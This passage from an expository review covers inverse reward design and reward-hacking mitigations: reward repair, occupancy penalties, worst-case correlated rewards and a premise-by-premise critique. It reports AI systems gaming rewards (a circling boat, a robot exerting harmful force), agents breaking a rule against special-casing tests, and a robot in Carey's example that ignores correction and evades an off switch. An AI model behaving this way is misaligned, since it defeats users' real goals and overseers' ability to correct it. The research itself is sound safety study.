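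$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal L^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal L^{-}$$

- $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard loss for learning from comparisons. It is high when the corrected reward predicts the person's answers badly.
- $\mathcal L^{+}$ penalises any correction to a pair that the original proxy already ranked correctly.
- $\mathcal L^{-}$ applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and penalises corrections to the trajectory the person preferred.

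Together, these terms favour taking points away from the circling boat. This suits most known cases of reward hacking, in which the proxy rewards bad behaviour too highly. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so the comparisons can eventually override this preference if the proxy is wrong in a different way.

The paper proves that if the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof assumes the person compares every pair of trajectories from the two policies without error, judging each trajectory by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. It also assumes that the corrected reward agrees with all of these comparisons and that $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ have shrunk to zero.

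The agent's policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so none of its trajectories scores lower under that reward than any trajectory from the reference policy. The corrected reward matches the person's preferences, so she does not rank any of the agent's trajectories lower either. The agent's true return therefore cannot be lower than the reference policy's.

This guarantee is modest, since a designer could get the same return by using the reference policy, and the theorem does not show that the agent's policy ever stops changing. The paper also bounds the total regret over $T$ rounds for a variant with extra exploration. This bound grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ and holds if the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The experiments did not use that variant.

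The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with simulated comparisons that contained random errors. In all four tasks, the repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. It did so even when the reference policy was randomly initialised. But in the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true return, so over-optimisation remained a risk.

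Repair does not need inverse reward design's assumption that the proxy already produces nearly the best behaviour in training, because people judge the behaviour that the proxy produces. However, the agent relies on the proxy everywhere until a comparison contradicts it, so nothing in the method makes it avoid lava before somebody has seen it cross some.

### A penalty for leaving the base policy

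Laidlaw and colleagues derived a method that needs no further human judgements from their definition of a correlated proxy. They proved a lower limit on the true return of any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the base policy never does:

$$\frac{J(\pi,r^*)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},r^*)}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde r)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde r)}{\sigma_{\tilde r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

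The left side is the improvement in true return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. If the right side is positive, the agent is not reward hacking under the paper's definition. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy reward. The designer can measure this improvement. The correlation $\rho$ measures how well the proxy tracks the true reward under the base policy.

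The remaining quantity, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

The bound holds because the proxy, in standard units, is $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. The agent can gain from the remainder only by changing how often it visits different states and actions. The square root is the most it can gain this way, so any further gain in proxy return must come from the true reward.

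Suppose $\rho = 0.8$, the divergence is 1, and the proxy return has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. The true return must then have risen by at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8$, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the same gain had required a divergence of 4, the lower bound would be about −0.38, and the designer could not be sure the true return had improved at all.

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty:

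$$J(\pi,\tilde r) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty based on KL divergence, but chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily. If the agent spends 10% of its time on something that the base policy does 1% of the time, this adds about 1 to the chi-squared divergence and 0.23 to the KL divergence. If the base policy does it 0.01% of the time, this adds about 100 and 0.69 respectively.

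The usual penalty also compares the probabilities of actions, not the situations they lead to. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that each action looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure accounts for that drift. It is harder to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's.

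The table gives median true returns over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language-model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
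| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not tested |

In traffic control, training on the proxy alone was disastrous, but adding the occupancy penalty achieved about 84% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the penalty achieved only about 11%, because it kept the agent close to a base policy that was far from the best. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives single answers. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty improved on the base policy by 0.57 points and the usual KL penalty by 0.44.

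These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty strength using the true return. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who does not know the true reward cannot do this.

### Training against every correlated reward

Liu and colleagues use the same correlation but plan for the worst case. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy. If $\tilde r$ is the proxy in standard units, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the problem reduces to maximising

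$$\rho\,\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde r] \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) - \mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde r]^2}$$

Any reward in the set is $\rho$ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first term is the agent's gain from the proxy's share, and the second is the most it could lose from the remainder. The squared term accounts for the part of the agent's departure from the base policy that follows the proxy, since the remainder cannot lower the reward for that part. In the example with a divergence of 1, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.38 to 0.46 standard deviations.

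This is close to risk-averse planning in inverse reward design. Liu and colleagues also avoid the problem of arbitrary constants, because every reward in their set has the same average under the base policy, which therefore serves as the reference point.

In a second version, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This excludes many implausible rewards and lets the designer see directly which weights would be worst for the agent. This version did well when it had the right features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from its set.

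In tests on the same five tasks, both versions had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method wherever the researchers applied them, and their true returns were competitive. The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it maximises worst-case return. Part of the difference also came from better estimates of the occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues' method improved too when the researchers trained the estimating network for longer.

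The designer still has to supply $\rho$. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic control to 0.9 in the insulin task. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$. The formula is also uninformative for states that the base policy never visits. When agents visited such states, the researchers left those trajectories out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how common the states were.

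### Methods without a model of the designer

Both correlation methods share the central idea of inverse reward design, that a proxy is reliable only where somebody had reason to choose it. That means the training environment in inverse reward design and the base policy's behaviour in the correlation methods. An agent that has never seen lava would avoid it under inverse reward design with a cautious planner, or under the correlation methods with a strong enough penalty.

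The correlation methods do not model why the designer chose the proxy, so they do not need a list of the other proxies she could have written, an estimate of her skill, or the difficult normaliser. They also work with large neural networks and with rewards that are not weighted sums of features.

However, the agent learns less from the proxy with an occupancy penalty than with inverse reward design. A robot that uses inverse reward design can freely take a new route across dirt because the terrain is familiar. An occupancy penalty discourages that route just because the base policy rarely took it. Liu and colleagues' version with known features is a partial exception, because what the agent learns about a feature in one place applies elsewhere.

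Other work uses different signs that a reward may be unreliable. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight where the agent's value estimates or simulated human ratings disagree.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem on catastrophe also doesn't account for where a designer chose her proxy. They assume that, for a given true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment the agent will face. A designer who tunes a reward in a warehouse built to resemble customers' homes breaks this assumption, because her choice depends on what those homes are like.

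### Rewards written by language models

In several recent systems, a language model does much of the designer's work. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes one of them, Eureka, which writes reward functions as programs, trains agents on them, and revises the programs using statistics from training. *RDA* (2026) adapts Singh and colleagues' reward design problem to this setting. The designer gives an instruction, such as a text or a video, and the system looks for the reward that produces the policy with the best score against that instruction.

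These systems solve the forward problem of finding a reward that works, and a single attempt is unreliable. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate fails, so its system has to run several times and select the best result. That system also derives its own measures of success from a description of the task, and these measures are another proxy that could be wrong.

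*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over the rewards that could explain a language model's behaviour, using pairs of outputs in which one is preferred. An auditor can tell from a wide posterior that very different aims would explain the same outputs. The method is inverse reinforcement learning, because its evidence is behaviour rather than a reward that somebody wrote.

Inverse reward design could in principle be easier to apply to a reward-writing system than to a person, because the system can record every candidate it tried, the environment it used and each candidate's score. An agent would then not have to guess which other proxies were available. But the system selects rewards by its own score, so the posterior would describe what that score measures. The agent would need further evidence to learn whether the person who gave the instruction wanted the same thing.

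## The argument for inverse reward design, premise by premise

The argument for inverse reward design has five premises:

1. The designer chose the proxy reward by judging the behaviour it produced in a training environment that the agent knows.
2. Her mistakes are random, and she makes small ones more often than large ones.
3. The true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates the agent considers.
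4. Where the remaining candidates disagree, the agent should act cautiously.
5. The agent chooses its actions by planning with a reward function.

If all five premises are true, an agent that infers a posterior over the true reward from the proxy reward and plans cautiously should avoid many harms its designer did not foresee. Each premise is open to objections.

### Premise 1: the designer judged the behaviour in training

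Most designers judge a reward by the behaviour it produces. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used for all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process. These authors wrote a weighted sum of features, trained an agent, and changed the weights or features until the agent behaved well.

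Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts write rewards for a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water. 83% of the experts' final rewards made the right behaviour optimal when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, because a reward that works in some layouts and fails in others is evidence of what its designer wants but a poor definition of it.

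However, these experts judged the behaviour of a particular learning algorithm, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal planner. The difference can be large. Trained on one reward that Booth and colleagues tested, the same algorithm collected 87,000 to 102,000 points of true reward with a discount factor of 0.8, but 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99. A robot that assumed the wrong discount factor would infer that the designer approved of behaviour she never saw.

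A more serious objection is that many exploits arise in the training environment itself. The CoastRunners boat found the lagoon exploit on the course where it trained. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this boat, but in their version, scoring points coincides with winning when the designer chooses the reward, and the loophole appears only later. They don't model the actual case, but a calculation with invented numbers shows what the boat would infer.

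Suppose the boat can either finish the race or circle. The designer could have chosen the game score as the reward, which makes the boat circle, or a bonus for finishing, which makes it finish. One candidate for her true reward values finishing at 2 and circling at 0, and the other has these values reversed. She chose the score. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who wanted the boat to finish would choose the score with probability 0.12, and one who wanted it to circle would choose it with probability 0.88. With equal priors, the boat therefore assigns probability 0.88 to her wanting it to circle. With $\beta = 2$, this rises to 0.98, so assuming that the designer chooses more reliably makes the error worse. Even if the boat starts with a probability of 0.9 that she wants it to finish, this falls to 0.55 with $\beta = 1$.

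Cautious planning may not help either. In Lavaland, the reference point that worked best was the behaviour the proxy produced in training, which for the boat is circling. Relative to that reference point, circling scores 0 under both candidate rewards and finishing scores −2 in the worst case, so a cautious planner would still choose circling.

One reply is that the boat should infer the designer's aim from the behaviour she expected the proxy to produce, not the behaviour it actually produces. The method allows this, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the agent model as the designer's model of what the robot will do. If the designer, like OpenAI, expected the score to make the boat finish, and the agent model includes that expectation, her choice between the two rewards provides no evidence and the boat keeps its prior. This is much better than near-certainty about the wrong aim,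 but the boat needs information about what its designer wrongly believed it would do.

Alternatively, the designer could watch the trained boat before anyone treats her proxy as evidence. If she keeps the proxy after seeing what the boat does, she has endorsed the behaviour. Jerry He and Anca Dragan extend this idea by searching for environments where a proxy may produce behaviour the designer did not expect.

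This works only for faults that she can see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise rewards. Two of its authors watched videos of the resulting policies and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks, but only at 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. In one care task, the robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from a video. The low correlations do not prove that the raters were wrong, because the benchmark scores could also be hacked. A scripted humanoid could score well on walking or crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

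Premise 1 is therefore reasonable when the designer watched the trained agent, could see what mattered, and kept the proxy. It fails when she wrote the proxy in advance and the agent exploited it in training, as in CoastRunners.

### Premise 2: the designer's mistakes are random

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats errors as independent, and suggest that later models allow for systematic bias. Systematic errors add up over many choices instead of tending to cancel out as independent errors do. If a designer made the same mistake in five environments like the one with dirt and grass, the robot would multiply the odds of about 7 to 1 from each and favour the wrong reward by about 22,000 to 1.

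According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts in the food-and-water study shared one such bias. They set their rewards by ranking how good each state was, often without considering how rewards add up over time. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A robot that took this policy as a good guide to what the expert wanted would infer that food hardly mattered.

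Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes beyond any particular bias. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$. An observer who knows the behaviour $\pi$ perfectly still cannot work out $R$, because every possible reward fits the behaviour with some planner. For example, the same behaviour could come from any of these people:

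- A rational person who values doing exactly what she does.
- A perfectly irrational person who has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst action.
- A person who has no preferences and would behave this way whatever her reward was.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones, because all three are about as simple as any explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and their result depends on using a reasonable programming language. They also argue informally that the correct explanation probably needs more information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price a person will pay for chocolate or wine.

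The same ambiguity exists in inverse reward design. The probability of a proxy depends on the designer's skill $\beta$ and her true weights $w$ only through their product. Reversing the sign of both leaves that probability unchanged, so a competent designer who dislikes grass and a perverse one who likes it are equally likely to write any given proxy. The robot reaches the right conclusion only because its makers assume $\beta$ is positive.

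Armstrong and Mindermann call this type of assumption normative because observations alone cannot establish it. They do not consider the problem hopeless, since people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, and so must share such assumptions. It is also quite safe to assume that an engineer is trying to write a good reward. A more practical question is how much harm a slightly wrong model of the engineer would do.

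Researchers disagree about this. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations. They proved that when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the robot's model of it and still lead the robot to infer a very different reward. But their proof relies on changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they proved a more encouraging result:

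$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward's parameters. On the right, the divergence measures how far the robot's model $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's behaviour $\pi^*$ in the situations she visits, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the expected squared error.

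Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this result assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a very small reward function and its negative are close together by this measure but rank policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they found that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

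Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from the standard models before the inference fails. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise one of the results. With enough data, a robot that assumes random errors can still learn which policies are best, but only if the person chooses the best actions most often, which someone with a consistent bias may not do. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. The robot wrongly infers that the larger one is not worth much more to her. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

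A robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she does not notice the cheaper packet. A robot that thinks she saw both infers that she likes the packaging. In most of the paper's simulations, such errors did not affect the robot's performance, but in the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. The paper lists proxy rewards among the types of feedback with this problem. Suppose Alice's warehouse had contained lava that her perception system could not recognise, and every reward she could write sent Rob across it. If Rob thought she could have written a lava penalty, he would infer from the missing penalty that she approved of him crossing the lava.

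Researchers can improve the model of the person by learning it from cases in which the true reward is known. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so they need not assume a particular type of irrationality. Researchers could do something similar for inverse reward design by asking people to write proxies for known goals, as Ratner and colleagues did in their experiments. But the method requires people to behave the same way during training and later use, and designers may make different mistakes in a grid world than in a real project.

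Premise 2 is false as a general description of designers, but the lava example hardly depends on it. Training included no lava, so the designer's choice of reward provides no evidence about lava, whatever her biases. A wrong model of her errors mainly affects what the robot learns about things that were in training, such as grass.

### Premise 3: the true reward is among the candidates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. In their example, a robot represents terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. Lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, an equal mixture of the two. If the reward is a weighted sum of the colours, the target's reward must equal the lava's plus the grass's. No such reward can penalise both lava and grass and still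 favour the target, so the robot cannot represent what Alice wants, however many proxies she writes.

A wrong set of candidates can also make a robot ignore correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that is uncertain about a person's reward and learns from her instructions. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so that the robot values the bad outcome at +54.

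A robot with this error takes the risky option whatever the person tells it, because every reward it considers favours that option. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, so the person loses 2.5 points on average. Even if she always gives the best advice, her expected return is about −1. Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because it sees no reason to stop. If the programmers make it obey the switch automatically, she can get 0.9 on average, but a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid the switch. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. A robot that is uncertain about the reward therefore still needs a shutdown mechanism that works when its beliefs are wrong.

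Even if the true reward is among the candidates, the evidence may not identify it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. They point out that most methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They instead choose the action or plan $x$ with the smallest possible loss in the worst case:

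$$\mathcal I = \min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\text{feasible set}}\;\mathcal L(r,x)$$

Here $\mathcal L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward, which for planning is the regret. The quantity $\mathcal I$ measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task. If $\mathcal I$ is too high, the designer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Whether a proxy is informative enough depends on where the robot will use it. In the example with a direct route across lava and a detour, $\mathcal I$ is 7, the largest regret from crossing. In a place without lava, the same proxy might be enough to choose a route with no regret.

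Lazzati and Metelli also show that the safest single reward may lie outside the feasible set. If the lava weight is either +10 or −10, the number closest to both is 0. Alice's proxy also gives lava a weight of 0, so a robot that replaced the two possible weights with this one number would treat lava just as the proxy does.

Nobody can guarantee that premise 3 holds, but a robot can sometimes detect when the premise fails. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should return to a safe policy if a person makes a choice that its model treats as impossible. Designers can also add candidates, as in the Lavaland experiments, where the robot could use 50 raw measurements to penalise lava. But when there are more candidates, more of them are usually consistent with the proxy, so the robot has to rely more on premise 4.

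### Premise 4: the agent should be cautious where candidates disagree

A cautious robot gives up unfamiliar benefits, like the pot of gold, and it needs a safe fallback. Stopping is safe for a robot in a garden but dangerous for a car in the fast lane. If a robot spent its training going in circles, as the CoastRunners boat did, repeating that behaviour is no safer.

A natural reply is that the robot can ask, since missing a benefit while waiting for an answer is usually less bad than falling into lava. But whether the robot would ask depends on what kind of caution it uses. Suppose it can ask Alice about lava before choosing a route, but loses 1 point for asking.

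| Plan | Return if lava is good | Return if lava is bad | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | 8 | −12 | −2 | −12 | 7 |
| Take the detour | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 13 |
| Ask, then choose | 7 | −6 | 0.5 | −6 | 1 |

A robot that maximises its worst-case return takes the detour without asking. If lava is bad, it will have to take the detour anyway, so asking would only lower its return. A robot that minimises its largest regret, as Lazzati and Metelli propose, asks first, and so does one that maximises its average return. Without the option to ask, both of these robots would cross the lava.

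Premise 4 is most convincing when the possible harm is permanent, the fallback is safe and nobody is available to answer questions. In other situations, strict worst-case planning can prevent the robot from getting the information that would make caution unnecessary.

### Premise 5: the agent plans with a reward function

The robot in Lavaland evaluates possible routes with a reward function and follows the best one, so changing the reward function changes what it does. Many trained agents, including language models, do not choose their actions this way. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward changes a network during training, and that the trained network does not necessarily aim for reward. If Turner is right, a trained network may have no reward function for a posterior to replace.

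The objection does not apply to every agent. Some robots and self-driving cars do plan with an explicit reward, and best-of-$n$ sampling uses one to choose among a language model's answers.

For other networks, developers could use inverse reward design before training by inferring the posterior, giving each state its lowest plausible reward and training the network on the result. This is compatible with Turner's view, which accepts that reward shapes behaviour. But if there is no lava in training, the network never receives the penalty for touching it, so the penalty has no effect. A planner can apply the penalty the first time it sees lava, while a network has to learn from examples and then generalise correctly. Developers would therefore need to include unfamiliar hazards in training, so they would still face much of the problem of foreseeing them.

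Turner's argument also allows that some networks may learn to seek high scores. The agents METR investigated and the models Beigi and colleagues trained both learned about their graders, but neither case shows that a network was maximising reward in general.

Premise 5 is therefore true of explicit planners, but for most trained networks, inverse reward design can only influence the training.

Language models also differ from the robot in Lavaland in that people give them instructions in words. An instruction, like those *RDA* turns into rewards, is also a proxy and can leave out just as much. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out, task descriptions usually specify what to achieve but little about how.

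The main idea of inverse reward design still applies here. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests and does not mention deleting the tests. She would probably have written the same request whether or not she minded the agent deleting them, because the possibility did not occur to her, so the agent should not treat her silence as permission.

The formal calculation is much harder to apply because it requires a known training environment, a list of other instructions the user could have given, and a prediction of what the agent would have done under each. Ordinary requests do not include this information. A language model may still interpret them well because it has learned from a lot of human writing, but it also has to act on its interpretation. The agents in Vaid's experiments that broke an explicit rule against special-casing had already been told what the user wanted,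 so they did not need a better way to infer it.
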